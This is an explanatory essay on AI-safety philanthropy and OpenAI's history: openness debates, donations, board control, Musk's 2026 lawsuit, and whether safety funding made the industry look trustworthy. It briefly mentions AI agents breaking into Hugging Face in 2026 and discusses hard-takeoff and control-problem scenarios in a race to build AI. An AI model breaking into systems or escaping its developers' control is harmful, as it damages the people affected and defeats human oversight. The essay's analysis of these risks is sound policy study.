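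The science journalist Adam Becker renewed the charge in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed*, he argues that technology billionaires expect humanity to spread through space, served by superintelligent AI, and that this vision is implausible and full of racism, sexism and brutal capitalism. He thinks it distracts from global warming, inequality and nuclear war, which he sees as political problems that no machine will solve. Lawfare describes his subject as a "sprawling and ill defined" ideology that is centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and grew out of analytic philosophy and science fiction.

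Becker, like O'Neil, groups people who long for superintelligence with people who dread it. This makes some sense, since both assume that such a machine is possible and would matter more than almost anything else. But a donor who expects a benevolent superintelligence has reason to speed it up, while one who expects a disaster may want to slow it down or pay for safety research. Evidence that the optimists are selling a fantasy therefore doesn't show that the pessimists wasted their money.

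He also argues that chatbots still invent facts and will go on doing so until an AI understands how words relate to the concepts behind them. When he asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain, it said no and gave the Eiffel Tower and skyscrapers in Dubai as other examples. Such mistakes are a good reason to distrust promises of a machine that solves every human problem. They are weaker grounds for thinking AI is safe, because a system can do damage without being reliable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, belonged to the same broad kind of technology as these chatbots.

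In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong eleven years earlier. At the 2015 conference he had met Chris Olah, who went on to pioneer the study of what happens inside neural networks and to co-found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who later shaped the character of Anthropic's Claude models; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. At the time, Matthews thought that staking a career on AI was a bad bet.

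Matthews traced his mistake to two habits. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and they weren't. He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism and required several leaps of imagination. He now gives much more weight to the forecasts of the people he once doubted. In 2024, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says the actual figure is on course to reach $650–700 billion.

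Matthews works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, as he discloses in the essay. It has paid for AI safety research since 2015, so by the standards of his own 2015 article, a reader might ask whether his new position has affected his views. As with the technologists, his job is a reason to check what he says. His main factual claim, that AI became enormously important much sooner than sceptics expected, is easy to check and true.

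He retracts only his dismissal of the possibility that AI would transform society. He does not say that he should have adopted the movement's exact estimate of the danger, on which its members disagreed then and still do. He still doubts some of their wilder predictions, such as AI-directed robot factories in the desert, and he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose forecasts went badly wrong. He also does not show that the movement was less white, male or technical than he had reported. The background he had blamed for narrowing its members' view may also have helped them notice AI before most people did, since so many of them worked with computers.

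The worriers could also have been right about the technology without making it safer. Some commenters on *The AI people have been right a lot* agreed that the worriers had forecast progress well, but doubted that their work had changed much, because companies would have wanted reliable and understandable products anyway. Another commenter suggested that the worriers might have caused the race to build AI to start earlier, partly by helping to launch OpenAI.

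## Why did the founding of OpenAI raise a different objection?

OpenAI's donors paid for a laboratory that would build AI, whereas the Future of Life Institute paid academics to study the risks of AI that other people were building. Some of OpenAI's donors could also govern the laboratory. Critics could therefore accuse these donors of adding to the danger as well as of choosing what researchers studied. The founders' emails, which OpenAI published in 2024 while Musk was suing it, support much of this objection. The founders privately expected to publish less as they got closer to their goal, worried about falling behind Google, and fought over who would be in charge. But the emails can't show that the race to build AI would have been slower without OpenAI, which in 2017 was still tiny compared with its competitors. The donors also lost control of the laboratory within a few years, because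 it needed far more money than they gave.

### What the founders promised

In their launch statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI's founders argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

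*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length from an interview in which Musk and Altman gave the journalist Steven Levy a fuller argument. Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether that would help a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good, so their many AIs could restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could stop a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

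The launch statement may have been more cautious at first than it is now. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes its call for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". The word "safely" would have given OpenAI a reason to withhold something dangerous. Three weeks before the launch, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, but he didn't mention this exception in the answers to Levy that Alexander quotes.

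### What the donors gave

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

The amounts that arrived were much smaller. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* gives these figures from the non-profit's tax filings:

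| Year | Contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $1.3 million |

Contributions over the seven years came to about $133 million, or 13% of the pledge. OpenAI says that less than $45 million came from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which is consistent with the filings. If so, Musk gave at most about a third of the donations and less than 5% of the sum he had offered to guarantee. In 2023 he said he had contributed about $100 million, but TechStory reported that this was hard to reconcile with the tax filings. His exact share is uncertain because the table doesn't list donors separately and OpenAI was opposing him in court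 when it published its figure.

OpenAI was rich compared with the institutes that only studied the risk. In 2016 it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million, roughly as much as MIRI's whole budget that year. Companies were competing fiercely for people who could build advanced AI, and a laboratory that wanted to lead had to match their pay.

### Would openness spread power?

OpenAI timed its launch to coincide with a conference chaired by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning. Three days later, in The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), Lawrence welcomed the promise to publish but doubted that it would achieve much by itself. He compared a machine-learning algorithm to a recipe, which still needs ingredients (the data) and an oven (a very large collection of computers). Facebook and Google already gave away many of their algorithms,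 and Lawrence thought they could do this because their real value lay in the data they kept. He suggested that a truly open AI would need a way to share data, which might be much harder to build.

Lawrence said more about data than about computers, but OpenAI soon found that computers were a serious obstacle too. In a June 2017 update to Musk, later published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever wrote that until recently a large cluster of machines had only allowed its owner to run more experiments at once, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single large experiment, he wrote, and the smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive was now 10 to 100 times larger. A student who downloaded OpenAI's free code would still lack the computers to repeat its work.

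Unequal access to computers and data was a problem for Altman's argument about individual empowerment. If everybody has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computers and data has the advantage, and that is usually somebody who was already rich or powerful. Open publication could still help other researchers learn and check results, but it couldn't put them on equal terms with Google.

### Would openness help the careless?

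Alexander was more worried that openness would work. He imagined that in the 1920s a group of rich and clever people, afraid that one country would monopolise atomic weapons, invented a bomb that anyone could make from the parts of a Model T Ford. A small mistake in building it would destroy half the world. They sent instructions to every household, and within a week such mistakes had destroyed the whole world.

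He thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed the main danger, because it assumed that somebody could control a superintelligence. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral will win any fair race because testing takes time. Dr. Good's best hope is that the best researchers join her and give her a long lead, but if she publishes what she learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing.

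Alexander acknowledged that openness would reduce the danger of a monopoly, but argued that this benefit was small. If AI improved slowly, competitors and governments would have time to restrain a company that became too powerful, as they had with Microsoft. If it improved so quickly that its owner could overpower a government before anyone reacted, a malicious owner would be a real danger, and OpenAI should not be giving such a person its research.

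Alexander's argument depends heavily on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly a cow's intelligence to far beyond a human's in about a month. Nothing like that had happened by 2026. He also worried too little about a slow takeoff, since a company can gradually gain a great deal of power while a government that could restrain it chooses not to. If there is a hard takeoff, though, his conclusion follows, and Musk and Altman had not addressed it in their answer to Levy.

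Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, made a more careful case that doesn't require progress to be as sudden. He separated the control problem, how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. Openness could help with the political problem while making the control problem harder.

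Suppose the finished system needs another six months of work before anyone can trust it. A laboratory with a two-year lead can stop and do that work. A laboratory whose competitors are a few weeks behind would have to give up its lead, possibly to somebody who cares less. The same applies if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. Publishing code and ideas brings the competitors closer together and adds more of them. To see why numbers matter, suppose for illustration that each competitor independently has a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one of *n* competitors will do so is:

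$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

This is about 10% with two competitors and about 64% with twenty. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. An agreement between them could reduce the risk, and one company's haste could increase it.

Bostrom also doubted Altman's claim that many AIs would keep each other in check, because they might all be copies of one published design and share its flaw. Even if they did balance one another, humans might not benefit. He noted that having many modern humans compete with each other did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them.

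He objected mainly to sharing source code and scientific ideas close to the time when somebody might use them to build a superintelligence. In 2015 that time seemed distant, and he thought openness about basic research would probably do some good in the meantime. He also thought laboratories should probably publish their safety methods and goals and let outsiders examine their plans. He quoted Musk's case for giving everyone AI and agreed that openness would make it less likely that one developer could keep all the benefits.

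### What the founders thought in private

Sutskever seems to have agreed with much of this. In an email to Musk about unsafe AI and a hard takeoff, he wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and he said it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup".

The fuller text, which Willison reproduces, adds that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Bostrom had noticed the same incentive. Researchers like to work where they can publish because publishing builds their reputations, so a laboratory that wants the best people has a reason to be open even if it has no interest in the public good.

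OpenAI therefore had a sensible private position but a misleading public one. When it changed course, people who had joined or supported it because Altman said everything would be available to everyone had reason to feel deceived, though those who shared Alexander's fears had reason to be relieved.

OpenAI's public position caught up in 2018, when it adopted a charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Linklaters' *Ovid's Unicorns* describes how OpenAI then initially withheld the trained model, training code and data for GPT-2, a program that generated text, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. Some researchers complained that this stopped academics from studying the system, and suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to improve its reputation. They were now asking for the data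 and the trained model as well as the recipe, which was close to Lawrence's original point.

### Did worried donors pay for the race they feared?

Some people who feared superintelligence thought OpenAI was making it more dangerous. In spring 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman (not the OpenAI donor Reid Hoffman) made their case most bluntly in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. In his account, rich people with no technical expertise heard a warning, gave money to people they trusted, and ended up funding the thing most likely to make the problem worse.

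He argued that if OpenAI's research was a step towards superintelligence, it would put pressure on DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, which had previously had a comfortable lead and could have slowed down to check its work. Publishing the results would also help other laboratories catch up. If the research was not a step towards superintelligence, which he thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the problem directly. He had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI, and none would say that they themselves thought the original plan was a good idea.

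Several readers disputed Hoffman's account of the competition. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, so it made little sense to describe a race between two. Another, Andrew Schreiber, thought that DeepMind's own AlphaGo had done far more to start a race. It had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won all 60 games against other professionals. Go has a very long history in China, Korea and Japan. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind's importance.

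Sutskever's figures suggest that OpenAI was not yet much of a threat. In July 2017 he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Hoffman's fear about money for other groups also looked doubtful by October, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million.

The founders' emails confirm that they saw themselves as being in a race. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was becoming more likely to succeed every year, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He wanted an impressive result within six to nine months so that talented people would take notice. In July 2017 Sutskever listed four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence), none of which was safety research: the best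 results in the field every year, more than eight times as many graphics processors, a staff of 200 by 2020, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

That list should be read with some caution because OpenAI chose which emails to publish, blacked out parts of them and was trying to win a lawsuit. Sutskever may also have had other plans for safety that he didn't need to explain to Musk. In the same email, he reports progress on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system, and predicts that OpenAI will completely solve that problem within weeks. Still, the list shows what he thought the laboratory had to do to matter, and it's very close to what Hoffman feared.

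OpenAI also led to more competitors than Hoffman had imagined. Musk left in 2018, saying that Google needed a serious rival and that he would build one himself at Tesla, and in 2023 he started another AI company, xAI. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had also worked at OpenAI. xAI and Anthropic, both leading AI companies, thus came partly from the group that the original donors had assembled. They and OpenAI might have appeared anyway under other names, since plenty of investors wanted to fund AI, but it seems unlikely that the donors slowed anyone down.

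### The case for working at the frontier

OpenAI's defenders could accept much of this and still think the laboratory was worth founding. They could argue that somebody was going to build advanced AI, and that a careful laboratory can influence how that happens only if it is among the leaders. Safety researchers at a leading laboratory can also test their ideas on the most capable systems, while outsiders have to guess what those systems will be like. People are also more likely to listen to researchers at such a laboratory. One of Hoffman's readers remarked that MIRI often struggled to get people to listen, but that people would take similar ideas seriously from a laboratory that also did excellent work on AI itself.

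Some early evidence supported this defence. Amodei, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, all of whom worked at OpenAI by 2017, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that even Hoffman cited as real safety work. Alexander had considered a gloomier version of the defence in 2015, when he wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by a Dr. Good who saw no other way to keep up with the Dr. Amorals.

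The weak point of the defence is the cost of keeping a laboratory at the frontier, which OpenAI had concluded by early 2017 would be billions of dollars a year. Donors had given OpenAI $13.8 million in 2016. Anyone who accepted the defence therefore had to accept that OpenAI would probably need investors, who would want a return and would not want it to pause.

### Open Philanthropy's board seat

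Open Philanthropy acted on this defence in March 2017, when it granted OpenAI $30 million. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed supporting the whole organisation for three years, although it acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and for more analysis of future policy problems.

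Open Philanthropy explained that safety would matter most if AI transformed the world within 20 years. It thought that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was right about OpenAI's importance, which few other funders had seen so early.

Open Philanthropy had considered the argument against openness and listed Alexander's essay among its sources. It had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping some discoveries secret might turn out to be important. By 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to this view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

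Open Philanthropy also disclosed close ties to OpenAI. Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Both researchers were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. It had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories most worth getting close to, but did not say which advisers it had asked. The judgement was defensible, though some of Hoffman's readers would have added Google Brain and Facebook to the list. For a grant this large, Open Philanthropy should have published an assessment by somebody with no connection to OpenAI.

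Ben Hoffman made a different criticism in his second post. Some people thought the seat was cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. Hoffman replied that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, and that the obvious candidate was the approval of the best-known funder of AI safety. Future donors might then treat the grant as an endorsement. (Whether safety funding gave companies a good reputation they hadn't earned is a larger question.)

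The tax filings undermine Hoffman's premise that the grant mattered little financially. If Open Philanthropy paid $10 million a year as planned, it provided about 30% of the donations OpenAI received in 2017 and 23% of those it received from 2016 to 2019. One of Hoffman's readers had warned him that a pledge is not the same as money received. He answered that if the grant did matter financially, it had helped expand an organisation that increased the risk. That objection is stronger than the one about approval, and it makes the defence of the grant depend entirely on how much Karnofsky achieved.

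It's hard to tell how much that was. The filings list him as a director from 2017 to 2021, so he was on the board when OpenAI adopted its charter and created a company that could take investors' money. He may have improved the terms of both. But his seat did not stop OpenAI from becoming a business, and Open Philanthropy's stated plan did not require him to try.

### Who controlled the laboratory?

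Doubts about OpenAI's governance began within days of its launch. In remarks reproduced by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies the ethics of automation, asked who would define the "good outcome" that OpenAI promised. He noted that some of its backers were known for libertarian views that much of the public might not share. Robohub's commentary *Artificial Intelligence and Nonprofits* (2015) saw no reason to assume that non-profit status would be enough for OpenAI to achieve its aims. Daniela Hernandez similarly worried that the group in charge was too narrow.

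The group was very narrow at first. In November 2015, Altman planned a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders. The filing for 2016 lists three directors: Musk, Altman and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Chris Clark.

The need for money soon led to a struggle over who would run OpenAI. In the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that it should have a for-profit arm. According to OpenAI, Musk then demanded a majority of the shares and asked to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his go-between, described him in a message as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning between 50% and 60%. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails* quotes a proposal under which he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". In September he registered a company for the purpose. The other founders refused his terms, arguing that no individual should have absolute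 control of OpenAI.

OpenAI says that Musk withheld his funding during these talks and that Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and operating costs. This episode is the clearest support for the original objection about private control. Musk had told the public that no small group should hold the power of AI, yet he was seeking personal control of a leading laboratory and could put its payroll at risk while he negotiated. OpenAI avoided his control because its other leaders resisted and another billionaire was willing to pay.

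Musk next suggested that Tesla should absorb OpenAI. In early February 2018 he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI use Tesla as its "cash cow". He called the email exactly right and added that even then the chance of matching Google was small. He resigned from the board on 21 February. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. It was a "capped-profit" company, which limited what investors could earn, and the non-profit controlled it. Microsoft began investing the same year. By 2021 the non-profit was receiving only a few thousand dollars in donations, so its donors had little financial power left. The non-profit's board still had legal authority over the company, and used it to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the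 board.

In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the change that October, after months of tense negotiation with California, so elected officials had more say over the final structure than the people who had paid for the laboratory in 2015.

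OpenAI's foundation is very rich on paper, but its independence is doubtful. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of its directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to hold to its mission. The foundation's wealth depends on the company's value, which gives it a financial reason not to insist on a costly delay. In December 2025 it announced grants of $40.5 million to American non-profits (Bloomberg, *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025), about 0.03% of the value of its stake.

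### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. He also sought damages, which SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) puts at up to $134 billion and Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts at $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had donated without conditions and had been willing to accept a for-profit company as long as he controlled it.

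Musk lost the case on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed those claims, along with the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promise. A separate question about competition law remained open.

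Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He was right that it left the main dispute undecided. On the verdict form, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on the allegations. The emails still make it awkward for him to defend the charity, because by September 2017 he had already registered a for-profit company to take over its work.

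## Did paying for safety research make the industry look trustworthy?

Paying for safety research probably did little to make the AI industry look trustworthy between 2015 and 2018. At least one think tank cited OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) when it urged the US government not to treat AI as a menace. But officials had other reasons for leaving the industry alone, and most companies that spoke about superintelligence dismissed fears of it instead of exploiting them. The best-documented case from those years involves research on AI ethics funded by companies, not by Musk or FLI. The objection is stronger in 2026, when executives of six AI companies signed safety promises that nobody can enforce and the US president praised them for policing themselves.

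### What the charge means

The charge of legitimation is that paying for safety research leads people to trust AI companies and their leaders, which can make outside control seem unnecessary. Open Philanthropy believed FLI's first competition had made a research subject respectable, but that is different from making companies trusted. A respected field that studies how AI could go wrong might well make people trust AI companies less. Some trust in companies is also deserved. The critics have a case if safety work brought companies more trust than it should have, or helped them avoid a rule they should have faced.

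Funding safety research could make the industry look trustworthy in several ways. Investors and customers who hear that AI might destroy the world also hear that it is powerful. A company with a safety programme can point to it when asked why it is building something dangerous. Companies can use voluntary measures to persuade legislators that no law is needed, and academics who join a company's projects lend it their reputations. If funding had these effects, there should be evidence of them.

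| Mechanism | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Companies plan warnings to win customers, or buyers respond to them | Companies play the danger down, or lose business by admitting it |
| A safety programme serves as a licence to build | Officials or investors accept a risky project because the programme exists | The programme stops a profitable product |
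| Voluntary measures forestall law | Legislators drop or weaken a rule and cite the measures | Companies seek binding rules, or the measures become law |
| Academics lend their names | People trust a company because of academics who have no power over it | The academics change what the company does |

An executive can sincerely fear AI and still help the company by saying so. Even if a company would benefit from a warning, that doesn't prove it gave the warning for that reason, or that it did benefit.

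### What people said at the time

There is little evidence from the period on whether paying for safety research made the industry look trustworthy. Andrew Ng came fairly close to claiming that it did when he spoke of whitewashing the loss of jobs, as did Ben Hoffman when he suspected that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's approval. Neither pointed to an official or a customer who trusted a company more as a result.

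A better example comes from the public comments the White House collected in the summer of 2016. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from several of them. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted officials to stop describing AI in alarming terms. He quoted OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity without having to make money as a sign that "leading technology entrepreneurs are ahead of the curve" on the implications of very advanced AI. He also quoted FLI, which had described a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. FLI thought the best way to win was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter", by supporting safety research.

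Hagemann's comment fits the charge. Musk had funded both organisations, and their existence gave Hagemann, who opposed alarm, a reason to recommend restraint. FLI had supplied the argument by presenting safety research as an alternative to slowing AI down. But Hagemann relied mainly on the claim that nobody could quantify the risk, and he could have written nearly the same comment if OpenAI had never existed.

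Other comments fit less well with the charge that the industry was frightening people to advertise its power. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose president had won an FLI grant the year before, also replied to the White House. It said that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. It wanted public money for safety research and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could not otherwise oversee them. The association therefore did not repeat the donor's fears or ask officials to leave the industry alone.

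### The Luddite Award

Some people in the technology world made the opposite complaint, that Musk and his allies were hurting the industry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, gives a yearly Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms. In December it listed ten nominees, including people who warned of an AI apocalypse, campaigners against "killer robots" and states that limited automatic licence-plate readers (ITIF, December 2015). It accused such people of persuading policymakers that innovation caused social problems. Gizmodo traced the first of these nominations to FLI's open letter.

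The AI "alarmists" won a public vote in January with 27%. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said that doomsday scenarios spooked policymakers and the public, and would probably erode support for research and adoption (ITIF 2016). He objected to Musk's "inflammatory comments", such as the one about "summoning the demon", but not to the grants. He found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research.

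Atkinson thought the warnings would make governments and investors more hostile to AI, while the critics of legitimation think that warnings and safety programmes made them more tolerant of it. They can't both be right about the same effect on the same people. A speech about extinction may both frighten and reassure a senator, but its overall effect is to make the senator more willing to restrict AI companies, less willing, or neither.

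Both complaints could be right about different audiences. Musk's warnings might have led an investor to conclude that AI was about to become very powerful and buy shares, and led a voter to ask for a law. His speeches and grants could also have had opposite effects, if the speeches frightened people who were then relieved to learn that somebody was paying for a solution. A critic who makes either complaint therefore needs to say who changed their mind and in response to what.

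Atkinson's prediction turned out to be wrong. Investment in AI grew enormously over the next ten years, and although it might have grown even faster without the warnings, the field was clearly not short of money. This growth doesn't show that the opposite complaint was right, because investors had good reason to fund a useful technology whether or not anyone feared it.

### What the White House decided in 2016

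In October 2016, the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council noted that "influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to the fear of losing control of AI. In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quotes, Obama said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", and he thought it somewhat prudent to watch for signs that general intelligence was approaching.

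The council nevertheless concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It believed that most private-sector experts thought AI with the breadth of human ability was at least decades away, and it agreed with them. It also argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether the fears were right or wrong. It thought the best way to prepare was to address milder risks that were already visible, such as threats to privacy and security, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

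The council reported that commenters generally agreed broad rules for AI research or practice would be inadvisable. The council preferred to adapt existing rules, such as those for cars and aircraft.

Policymakers were therefore not alarmed in the way Atkinson feared. The council justified its restraint by saying that the danger was distant and existing law was adequate, and it did not cite the industry's safety work. This is fairly good evidence that safety money did not buy lenient treatment in 2016. Comments like Hagemann's may have contributed a little to the consensus, but the council could have reached the same conclusion without them.

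The claim that the same policies would work whether or not superintelligence is possible was too convenient. The power to make every laboratory stop training its largest systems, for example, makes good sense only if superintelligence is possible. One critic, who had called for democratic control of AI since publishing the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the government had made weak recommendations on transparency because it underestimated the technology. This critic saw taking superintelligence seriously as a reason to demand more outside control.

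### Musk asks for a regulator

Musk did ask for such a power on 15 July 2017, when he told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". He argued that by the time governments reacted to a disaster it would be too late (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). He also said that companies could not solve the problem themselves, because if one paused to make sure its work was safe, its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. Regulators therefore had to make all the teams pause, he argued.

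Musk wanted a new agency to find out what AI companies were doing and then write rules, according to Higgins in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. He predicted that most AI companies, though not his own, would "squawk" that this would stop innovation.

The speech is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk was using fear, or safety grants, to protect the industry from the law, because someone with that aim would not normally ask state governors for a regulator. His motives may still have been mixed. OpenAI was far behind Google, so a pause for everybody would have hurt Google more. He also did not favor regulation in general, since AP reported that at the same meeting he asked governors to lift laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

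In Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks proposed another target for regulation: "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." The challenge was fair because Tesla's software was already on the roads. In 2017, a regulator for superintelligence would have cost Musk much less than a strict one for driver assistance.

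Hardly anyone in the industry supported Musk. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said that "we will always be in charge of our technology", and Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, complained of needless fear about a dystopian future. Big Think reported that Zuckerberg found arguments for slowing AI down "really questionable". In Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*, Subbarao Kambhampati accused Musk of distorting the public debate. Kambhampati was a trustee of the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded the year before. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know what we are dealing with".

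Executives at Amazon, Toyota and Facebook could have agreed that their technology was powerful enough to threaten civilisation, but they told people not to worry. This is the strongest evidence from the period against the idea that AI companies promoted themselves by talking about extinction. If anything was making the industry look safe without new laws in 2017, it was the executives' reassurance, which Musk was contradicting.

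Independent experts disagreed in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Oren Etzioni said that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Martin Ford, who writes about automation, thought Musk's concern was legitimate but opposed immediate rules because he believed the United States must not fall behind China.

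Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, was not too worried about superintelligence because a "healthy research community" was working to make it safe, and he expected the researchers to find the necessary safeguards in time. Donors had helped to build that community, so their money had reassured at least one expert about the technology, though not about the companies. Walsh wanted governments to start regulating biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the use of personal data at once, and he said technology companies had begun to regulate themselves to avoid being regulated. His remark is one of the clearest statements from the period of the claim that voluntary measures forestall law, but he was talking about corporate self-regulation and didn't mention Musk's grants.

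### Company money and AI ethics

Rodrigo Ochigame made that claim in much more detail in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued that technology companies were promoting "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on what they sold.

A government can let companies follow voluntary principles, require technical changes that cost them little, or restrict or ban a technology. Ochigame observed that companies tend to accept the first two and oppose the third. In 2019, San Francisco and several other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Large companies may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can more easily afford specialist staff to comply with it than small competitors can.

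Ochigame's main example was the Partnership on AI. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement about a California bail law that expanded the use of software to help decide who should stay in jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software altogether, but the Partnership drafted a list of minimum requirements for using it responsibly. One colleague warned in writing that the membership of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union served "a legitimating function", although neither had any power in the Partnership. Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, complained privately that the Partnership watered down what his researchers tried to say, but the lab remained a member.

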